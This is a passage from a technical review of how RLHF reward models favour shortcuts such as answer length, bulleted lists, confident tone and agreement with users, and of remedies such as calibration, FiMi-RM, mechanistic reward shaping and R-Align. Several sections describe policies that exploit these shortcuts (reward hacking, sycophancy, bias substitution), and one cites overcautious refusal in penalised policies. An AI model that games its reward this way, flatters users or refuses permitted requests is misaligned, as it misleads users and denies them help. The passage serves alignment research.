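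Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate length bias using only the scores and lengths of the answers. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, and that the true reward does not vary with length on average. The average score at each length then equals the bias plus a constant, which cancels in comparisons between two answers.

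To estimate this average, they fit a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving most weight to the closest lengths and little to outliers. Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve, and

corrected score = score − height of the curve at the answer's length.

For example, if answers of 1,000 characters average 1.5 points and answers of 2,000 characters average 2.5, the correction subtracts one point from the longer answer's lead. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor, and a few hundred scored answers are enough to fit the curve.

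Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models. The average size of the correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining the curve with a fixed deduction of 0.001 points per character raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average and lowered it by about one point in the worst case. They fitted the curves to the benchmark's own answers, so the experiment does not test whether a curve carries over to new data. Using the same method to correct for formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

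They also used the corrected scores to label answers from two language models, then trained the models on these labels with DPO. This raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B, compared with training on the original scores. The fixed deduction alone was also competitive, but it needs tuning for each reward model because reward models score on different scales.

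The main weakness of calibration is that it assumes true reward does not vary with length. Where longer answers are more often correct, it removes some of the reward for correctness. The unconditional penalty of Wang and colleagues has the same problem.

Calibration across prompts can also leave a bias within prompts. When Fein and colleagues applied the method to sets of 64 answers, the average size of the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average within prompts stayed at about 0.1.

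### Fitting a curve, then retraining

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also fit a curve to scores and lengths, but use it to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model. A small neural network then learns to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, the team retrains the reward model with

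loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation of the score with the network's prediction|.

The reward model and the small network take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve stays up to date as the reward model changes.

In the fitted curve, scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, then showed no clear trend. A constant deduction per token would therefore correct medium-length answers too much or short ones too little.

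Zhao and colleagues compared the method with ODIN on 7-billion-parameter models, using comparisons from HH-RLHF. The win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting model.

| | Ordinary | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.8% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy, chosen answer longer | 80.1% | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy, chosen answer shorter | 58.7% | 60.0% | 67.4% |
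| Win rate, best of 8 | 70.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Average length, best of 8 (characters) | 752 | 550 | 660 |
| Win rate, DPO | 68.1% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| Average length, DPO (characters) | 777 | 756 | 621 |

FiMi-RM nearly closes the gap between the two kinds of pair, while ODIN barely changes it. Overall accuracy falls because relying on length helps on this test, where the chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs. The policies improve only modestly, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model the DPO win rate rose by only 0.2 points. Zhao and colleagues also question whether the ideal correlation between length and reward is zero, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

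### What each method needs and what it can destroy

| Method | What developers must supply | Extra work | Useful signal at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | A measure of the shortcut | A second head during training | Quality that varies with length |
| InfoRM | A bottleneck strength | Training with a random code | Qualities that annotators' choices reflect only weakly |
| CausalRM | Strengths for four extra terms | Training with two codes, a decoder and an adversary | The same as for InfoRM |
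| Mechanistic reward shaping | Answers that differ in the shortcut | A few hundred examples and one projection per answer | Anything else that varies along the direction |
| Post-hoc calibration | A measure of the shortcut and a set of scored answers | Seconds of computation | Quality that varies with length on average |
| FiMi-RM | The length of each answer | A small network and a second round of training | The same as for post-hoc calibration |

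If a developer has a finished reward model and a known shortcut, it makes sense to try the two corrections that need no retraining first, because they take little effort and are easy to weaken or undo if they remove something useful.

The best strength can differ a lot between reward models. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for labels of low, medium and high confidence. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength (α = 1), but fell to 0.01 at 1.5. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the correlation started at 0.35, barely changed at half strength and fell to 0.13 at full strength. In that model, the preference for confident labels already contained useful information about correctness. Developers need answers of known correctness to find the right strength, but not to find the direction.

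### Why agreement resists a linear correction

Mechanistic reward shaping subtracts the same amount from the reward for every unit of a feature, whatever the prompt. This suits padding, which never improves an answer, but not agreement with the user, which goes with a good answer when the user is right and a bad one when the user is wrong.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove a direction for agreement in the same way as for length. They measured how often a user's wrong suggestion switched a reward model away from a correct answer, and how often a correct suggestion fixed a mistake. For the AllenAI model on MMLU, removing the direction reduced harmful switches from 50% to 36%, but it also reduced helpful ones from 83% to 37%. On school maths, harmful switches by the same model rose from 76% to 89%, and helpful ones fell from 96% to 28%. Removing agreement also discards the evidence that a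 user's suggestion provides about the answer, which is most valuable when the reward model would otherwise get the answer wrong.

The reward models' internal representations are consistent with this explanation. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to separate two groups of answers, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers separating long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Removing one direction lowered the scores to between 0.51 and 0.77, so that direction held most of the information about length. Classifiers separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones scored only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal. The two kinds of agreement look much alike in the last hidden layer, so a linear correction can't easily remove one and keep the other.

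However, the classifier only has to tell long answers from short ones in the length test, whereas in the agreement test it has to tell justified agreement from unjustified agreement. A comparable length test would require it to separate useful detail from padding, which might be just as hard. Length was a simple cue in the maths experiments partly because correctness stayed fixed, but in open-ended writing it may be as hard to correct as agreement.

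## Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the trained policy

Researchers mostly judge remedies for shortcuts by the reward model's accuracy at ranking fixed pairs of answers. Developers care about the quality of the policy, which can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. For example, the reward model that Kim and colleagues retrained to remove length bias stayed close to chance on RewardBench but produced a better policy. FiMi-RM lost accuracy while its policies improved. These are single comparisons, but several teams have since compared accuracy with policy results across a range of reward models.

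### RewardBench 2

The largest comparison uses *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that real users asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and it passes only if the correct answer scores highest, so guessing passes 25% of the time. These prompts cover facts, maths, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Another part has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the test also checks whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

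The team first tested best-of-N. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an AllenAI language model trained only on example answers, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. This setting favours a strong correlation, because when the team tried better language models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less.

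They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3.

| Reward model built on | Comparisons used | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu's, alone or with Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
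| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu's, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork's only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu's, alone or with Skywork's | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, the RewardBench 2 scores differ by 19 points and the PPO results by about one. The best of these policies was trained with the second least accurate of the nine reward models. Malik and colleagues note that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result, with reward models of different benchmark accuracy doing about equally well in PPO.

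Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72, calculated from the printed figures. The positive correlation depends entirely on the three reward models with flipped labels. Without them, the correlation is −0.72 for PPO, though still 0.66 for best-of-16. RewardBench 2 can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but developers using it to choose among reasonable ones would have picked some of the worst for PPO.

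Most of the reversal comes from the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Different developers trained Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, in different ways. With the same comparisons and training settings, two reward models built on Llama Instruct selected better answers from the Tulu policy than one built on Tulu did (56.4 and 55.7 against 53.8). But PPO with the two Llama Instruct reward models produced much worse policies than PPO with the Tulu one (54.5 and 55.8 against 60.4).

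The Llama-based reward models could evidently judge the starting policy's answers, and Malik and colleagues do not establish why PPO went wrong. The policy may have moved towards answers that these reward models judge badly. The reward models' scores may also have been too large for the KL penalty, which was the same in the main runs (β = 0.05). The gap remained when they repeated the runs with β = 0.0325, but a higher β would have tested the second explanation better. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own lineage.

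Controlling for style does not solve the problem. The three Llama-based reward models also had the highest averages on RM-Bench, at 70–71%.

### Reward models with graded noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied accuracy directly. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. Each reward model in turn played the part of the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 combinations. For each one, they optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against both reward models and computed

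share of gain kept = true gain from optimising the copy / true gain from optimising the true reward.

If optimising the true reward raises it by 2 points and optimising the copy raises the true reward by 1.5, the share is 0.75. The Spearman correlation between this share and the copy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

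Accuracy would predict the policy very well if a reward model's errors were independent noise. Suppose that a score is the true reward plus such noise, and that both are normally distributed. With ρ as the correlation between the score and the true reward,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π
true gain per point of score = ρ².

At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71, so each extra point of score raises true reward by 0.5 points. At 90% accuracy, the gain is 0.9 points. True reward never falls in this model, however hard the policy optimises.

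Some of the reward models did not fit this pattern. Heavy best-of-N selection hardly lowered true reward when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward. It lowered true reward for nearly all the copies when the model trained with 15% of labels flipped was used instead, even at similar accuracy. Errors that depend on an answer's content, as a shortcut's do, could cause such a fall.

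Like the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this one cannot detect shortcuts that the reward model used as the true reward shares with its copies. Such shortcuts are likely here because all ten reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they name the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of comparisons. The upper rows of the table give their accuracy, and the lower rows give the share of correct verdicts for which the written reasoning was wrong.

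| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team used PPO to train a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. An answer earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of maths, science, code, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

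Both runs used the same reward scale, so a difference in scale cannot explain the collapse. Unlimited growth in length cannot explain it either, because answers more than 40–60% longer than the reference answer automatically received a reward of −1.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to reward models reaching correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, and the other is cold. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the list is easy to scan. If the list decided the verdict, the reward model is relying on a shortcut and might choose a cold answer that contained the list over a sympathetic one that didn't. A policy trained on its verdicts could then earn rewards by adding lists.

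To find where the reward model's reasons were wrong, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then check whether the reward model had named the same decisive points. People also checked 53 of the cases, and Gemini's judgements agreed well with theirs (F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

This is indirect evidence of shortcut reliance, because the check also fails vague explanations and could fail a valid reason that differs from Gemini's. A written explanation also may not show what determined the verdict. Moving the list to the other answer and asking for a new verdict would directly test whether the list affected it.

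The remedy, R-Align, changes how the reward model is trained. In the usual method, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. With R-Align, it receives 1 only if the verdict is correct and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that its explanation matches the reference. The table gives results on HelpSteer3 and the resulting Qwen3-8B policy's average score on eight tests. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9.

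| Reward model | Accuracy | Wrong reason | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the larger model on verdicts alone made it more accurate but also made wrong reasons more common. At both sizes, the policy trained with the R-Align reward model scored about two points higher than the one trained with the verdict-only model. Much of this gain comes from open-ended tests that a language model grades. With the smaller R-Align model, the policy's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9. Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's better judgement,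 which the reward model learns from the reference explanations.

Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's average, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the set of comparisons. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a correct reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference is due to RRM-32B. For the six reward models in the table, the stricter measure still correlates more strongly with the policy's average than accuracy does, but the gap is smaller, at 0.81 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.81.

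### What accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but the optimised policy also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score acts like halving β. In the earlier example with quality and length, doubling the scores at a β of 0.25 would leave accuracy unchanged but lower the average true value from 0.75 to −0.25. GRPO removes such differences in scale because it rescales the scores in each group.

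**The spread of scores over the policy's own answers.** In the same example, the covariance between score and true value, which determined how fast true value changed, is the product

correlation × standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of true values.

Accuracy tells us something about the correlation between a reward model's scores and the true quality of the answers, but it doesn't measure the standard deviation of the scores. For example, a reward model could rank every answer perfectly but score all of the policy's usual answers between 0.50 and 0.52, and use the rest of its range only for answers that the policy almost never writes. Its accuracy would be 100%, but the policy would learn very slowly.

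Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, is slow when the reward model's scores vary little. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer.

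The researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from an existing dataset. The table includes three of these models. They also compressed the true reward's scores while keeping its rankings. All the scores were on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance over the policy's answers | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, dataset answers |
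|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on dataset answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and they caution that the sign can differ with other reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Early in training, optimizing one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than optimizing the true reward directly.

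That advantage did not last with longer training, because the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. Variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves, while accuracy affects how far it can improve before a higher score stops bringing a higher true reward.

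A shortcut adds to the variance of the score, so high variance is not desirable in itself. In the quality-and-length example, half of the variance comes from length. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest variance for every policy. Training a policy against it raised its score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. Among the other three, the best choice depended on the policy.

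A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which answers are in the test pairs. In the table, the reward model trained only on dataset answers is among the most accurate on fixed pairs and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained this way taught the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on answers from the policy they were about to optimise did little to improve predictions of the results. The correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The answers came from the policy before training, and PPO then changes what the policy writes. Consistent with this, PPO results were easier to predict from pairs in which the better answer ranked near the top, closer to what an optimised policy writes. But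 developers cannot collect the optimised policy's answers before training it, which is one reason no fixed test set can guarantee that a remedy works.

### Tests that come closer to use

Accuracy is still worth measuring. Reward models trained with flipped labels gave the worst policies in the RewardBench 2 experiments, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Accuracy predicts best-of-N results better when the test resembles the task. Wen and colleagues found that best-of-N results on code had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy on pairs of programs, but only 0.46 with accuracy on maths pairs. With PPO, matching the test prompts to the task did not reliably improve the prediction.

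Accuracy can also be weighted so that harmful errors count more. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) observes that some wrong rankings do little harm in policy-gradient training and some even help. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted versions usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than unweighted accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs has one answer that meets the user's stated criteria and one that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality, though the answers that avoided the criteria scored somewhat lower. The best reward model tested reached about 75% accuracy.

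The team then used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a judge model scored the answers against the same users' criteria. The Spearman correlation between reward-model accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations were lower for two older sets of personal preferences, from Chatbot Arena and PRISM Alignment, at 0.09 each for best-of-16 and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

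This gives some support to testing reward models under conditions close to their intended use, but Ma and colleagues go too far when they call their benchmark a faithful predictor. With only six reward models, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The benchmark also shares its questions and criteria with the final evaluation, unlike the older test sets. The benchmark did identify the best reward model for both uses, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model. But the least accurate of the six, a smaller InternLM2 model with an average accuracy of 54%, produced the second-best policy, and PPO with two of the more accurate models made the policy worse.

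## When removing one shortcut sends the policy to another

A correction can remove a reward model's reliance on length and still leave the policy no better, because the features of an answer vary together. When the reward no longer favours length, the policy writes shorter answers, and these may also be more confident or more flattering. If the reward model favours those features too, the policy may exploit them more than before. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift bias substitution when true quality does not improve. Earlier work on image classifiers similarly found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened a network's reliance on others.

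### An example with length and confidence

Suppose that length and expressed confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The score gives each feature a weight of 0.5, and β is 0.5. In the earlier example with quality and length, the two features were independent, so each moved only according to its own weight. Here a reward for one feature also moves the other:

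change in mean confidence = (weight on confidence − 0.5 × weight on length) / β.

Swapping the two features gives the change in mean length.

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Mean length | Mean confidence | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |

Before the correction, the reward for length partly offset the reward for confidence. Setting the weight on length to zero removes this offset, so the effect of the confidence reward on the policy doubles. Answers also become shorter than the reference policy's, even though the score no longer depends on length, because confident answers tend to be short.

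The correction would look successful in most tests, because the reward model no longer relies on length, its weight on confidence is unchanged, and the policy's answers are shorter. The KL divergence is also the same in the first and last rows. If true quality is independent of both features, the correction doesn't change it, so the result is bias substitution.

The result depends on the sign of the correlation. When the correlation is +0.5, both means rise by 1.5 before the correction. Setting the weight on length to zero then lowers mean length to 0.5 and mean confidence to 1, so removing one shortcut also weakens the other.

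Evidence from real answers is mixed on whether penalising length would encourage other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that language models sometimes write longer answers when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. They also analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. But they also cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026), where a policy trained to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy became both wordier and more sycophantic.

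### A length penalty in GRPO

To look for substitution in an actual policy, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general prompts from UltraFeedback. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the answers, and the team subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with each value, using different random seeds. With λ at 8, an answer loses 8 points relative to one that is 100 tokens shorter. This is a strong penalty, since a margin of 3 points already means a 95% predicted preference.

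The team then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The policy gave its best answer and the probability that it was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. The team also tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on a sycophancy test in which the user questions the policy's answer. The fifth row of the table shows how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

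| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

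Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the later changes. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and both confidence measures were statistically significant. MMLU accuracy held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04. The fall in accuracy varied a good deal between runs, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 was 29% to 52%.

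Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to get lower scores from reward models. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence when it scored the trained policy's answers. They propose testing this by comparing answers to the same prompt while controlling for length. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy without changing how the policy expresses confidence.

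Even if the explanation is right, greater confidence does not by itself make an answer wrong. The result meets their definition of substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell, whether or not one caused the other. The penalty might have directly damaged the policy's recall of facts and slightly raised its confidence as a side effect.

The reward model had also given the policy little length bias for the penalty to correct. Without the penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, although a 256-token limit during training may have kept the increase small. At λ = 4, the average returned to about its starting level, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where the penalty made answers much shorter than they had been before training. This is good evidence that a strong length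 penalty can cause other problems, but weaker evidence about whether a correction that only removes an existing bias does so.

The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It also measures true quality by factual accuracy, without rating the kind of open-ended answers the policy was trained to write. Those answers might have improved by becoming shorter.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) offers some support for Lamparth and colleagues. In it, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to three other language models during PPO. The penalised policies' win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusal. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure whether refusals were more common than in policies trained without the penalty.

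### Correlations across prompts and within them

A correction can also fail on the shortcut it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models. Post-hoc calibration subtracts the average score at each length, and mechanistic reward shaping removes a direction for length. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose the best one with and without each correction. The team fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

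On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but within prompts it rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

Calibration can strengthen the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model ignores length when it compares answers to one prompt, but gives higher scores on prompts that call for long answers. A curve fitted to all the scores will then rise with length, say by 1 point per 500 characters. If two answers to one prompt have equal scores and lengths of 500 and 700 characters, calibration subtracts 0.4 points more from the longer one, which creates a preference for short answers that the reward model did not have.

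The correlation within prompts is the one that affects the policy, because neither best-of-N nor policy training chooses between answers to different prompts.

The table gives the correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen before it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After reward shaping | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, reward shaping |
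|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned all three Skywork models' preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. Mechanistic reward shaping brought every correlation between reward and length closer to zero and improved the choices of four of the five reward models. One likely reason is that this method finds its length direction by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt.

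On school maths problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models with a preference for longer answers to the same problem. This could happen if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The fitted curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would favour longer answers. Calibration lowered the share of correct answers chosen with the AllenAI model from 71.5% to 67.9%. Mechanistic reward shaping raised this share by 3.6 points for DeBERTa and changed it by at most 0.2 points for the others.

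The correlation within prompts is a better measure of what selection responds to, but it does not reliably predict whether the chosen answers improve. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest remaining correlation after calibration, yet its choices improved slightly. Mechanistic reward shaping removed most of the AllenAI model's correlation, but its choices became worse. Most of the differences are small. The team did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so the failures could be due to substitution or to a loss of useful information about quality.

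The comparison may also favour mechanistic reward shaping, which Fein and Lamparth helped to develop, because the team ran calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. This follows the original implementation, but Huang and colleagues had found that a strength about 40% higher worked best on RewardBench.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised with the original reward model to one optimised with the corrected version. They measure the change in average true quality and in the average of each of the other spurious features on a chosen list.

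| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carries useful information. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second case in reward models. Balancing the training data by length and scoring length separately each more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

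The definitions count any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. If a length correction made the policy less sycophantic but also less accurate, the result would count as bias substitution, even though the policy would exploit both shortcuts less than before. Results should therefore include the direction of each change along with the label.

### What a fixed test set cannot show

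Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can give identical results whether removing a shortcut succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, substitutes another shortcut or overcorrects. This holds even if the test uses the true reward of every answer, which real benchmarks do not have.

A version of their construction adds quality as a third feature to the length-and-confidence example. The score weights length, confidence and quality at 0.5 each, β is 0.5, and the correction sets the weight on length to zero. The three features are independent in the test set, so length only adds noise to the reward model's estimate of quality, and the correction raises its accuracy there from 70% to 75%.

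Developers then use the same two reward models with different reference policies. Quality and confidence are always independent, but their correlations with length vary between policies.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in mean confidence | Change in mean quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
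| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The test set improvement is the same in every row, and the policy's mean length always falls by 1. The outcome depends on what the reference policy's longer answers are like. If they tend to be better, removing the reward for length also removes some of the pressure towards quality. A larger test set, or one that covers more features, would not help if it contained no information about the reference policy.

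The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the test answers come from a different source than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, researchers can estimate the outcome without any training by weighting each answer by an exponential of its score, as in the formula for the optimised policy. The estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

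In the simple case above, developers could distinguish all five rows by sampling answers from their reference policy and measuring how length varies with confidence and quality. These measurements would also be an easy warning sign to check in practice, although the correlations in the reference policy's answers may not hold after long training.

### What measuring the policy's answers can show

A second theorem is that researchers can identify the outcome correctly if they measure true quality and every listed spurious feature in the answers of both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes, but the theorem is still useful because it specifies what a study must report.

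It assumes that both policies are optimal under the KL-penalised objective, that researchers can measure true quality, and that they have correctly divided the listed features into spurious and relevant ones. Real training meets these conditions only approximately. Even a perfect result would rule out substitution only among the listed features. For example, a study that tracked length, confidence and sycophancy would miss a shift to invented quotations.

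The classification also uses only averages. If a correction made half the answers much more confident and the other half much less confident, the average might stay the same.

Measured averages also differ because of sampling error, so Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as real if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. Testing ten independent features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one change when none exists. Very large samples make even trivial changes statistically significant, so a study should also decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

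### The survey of 30 papers

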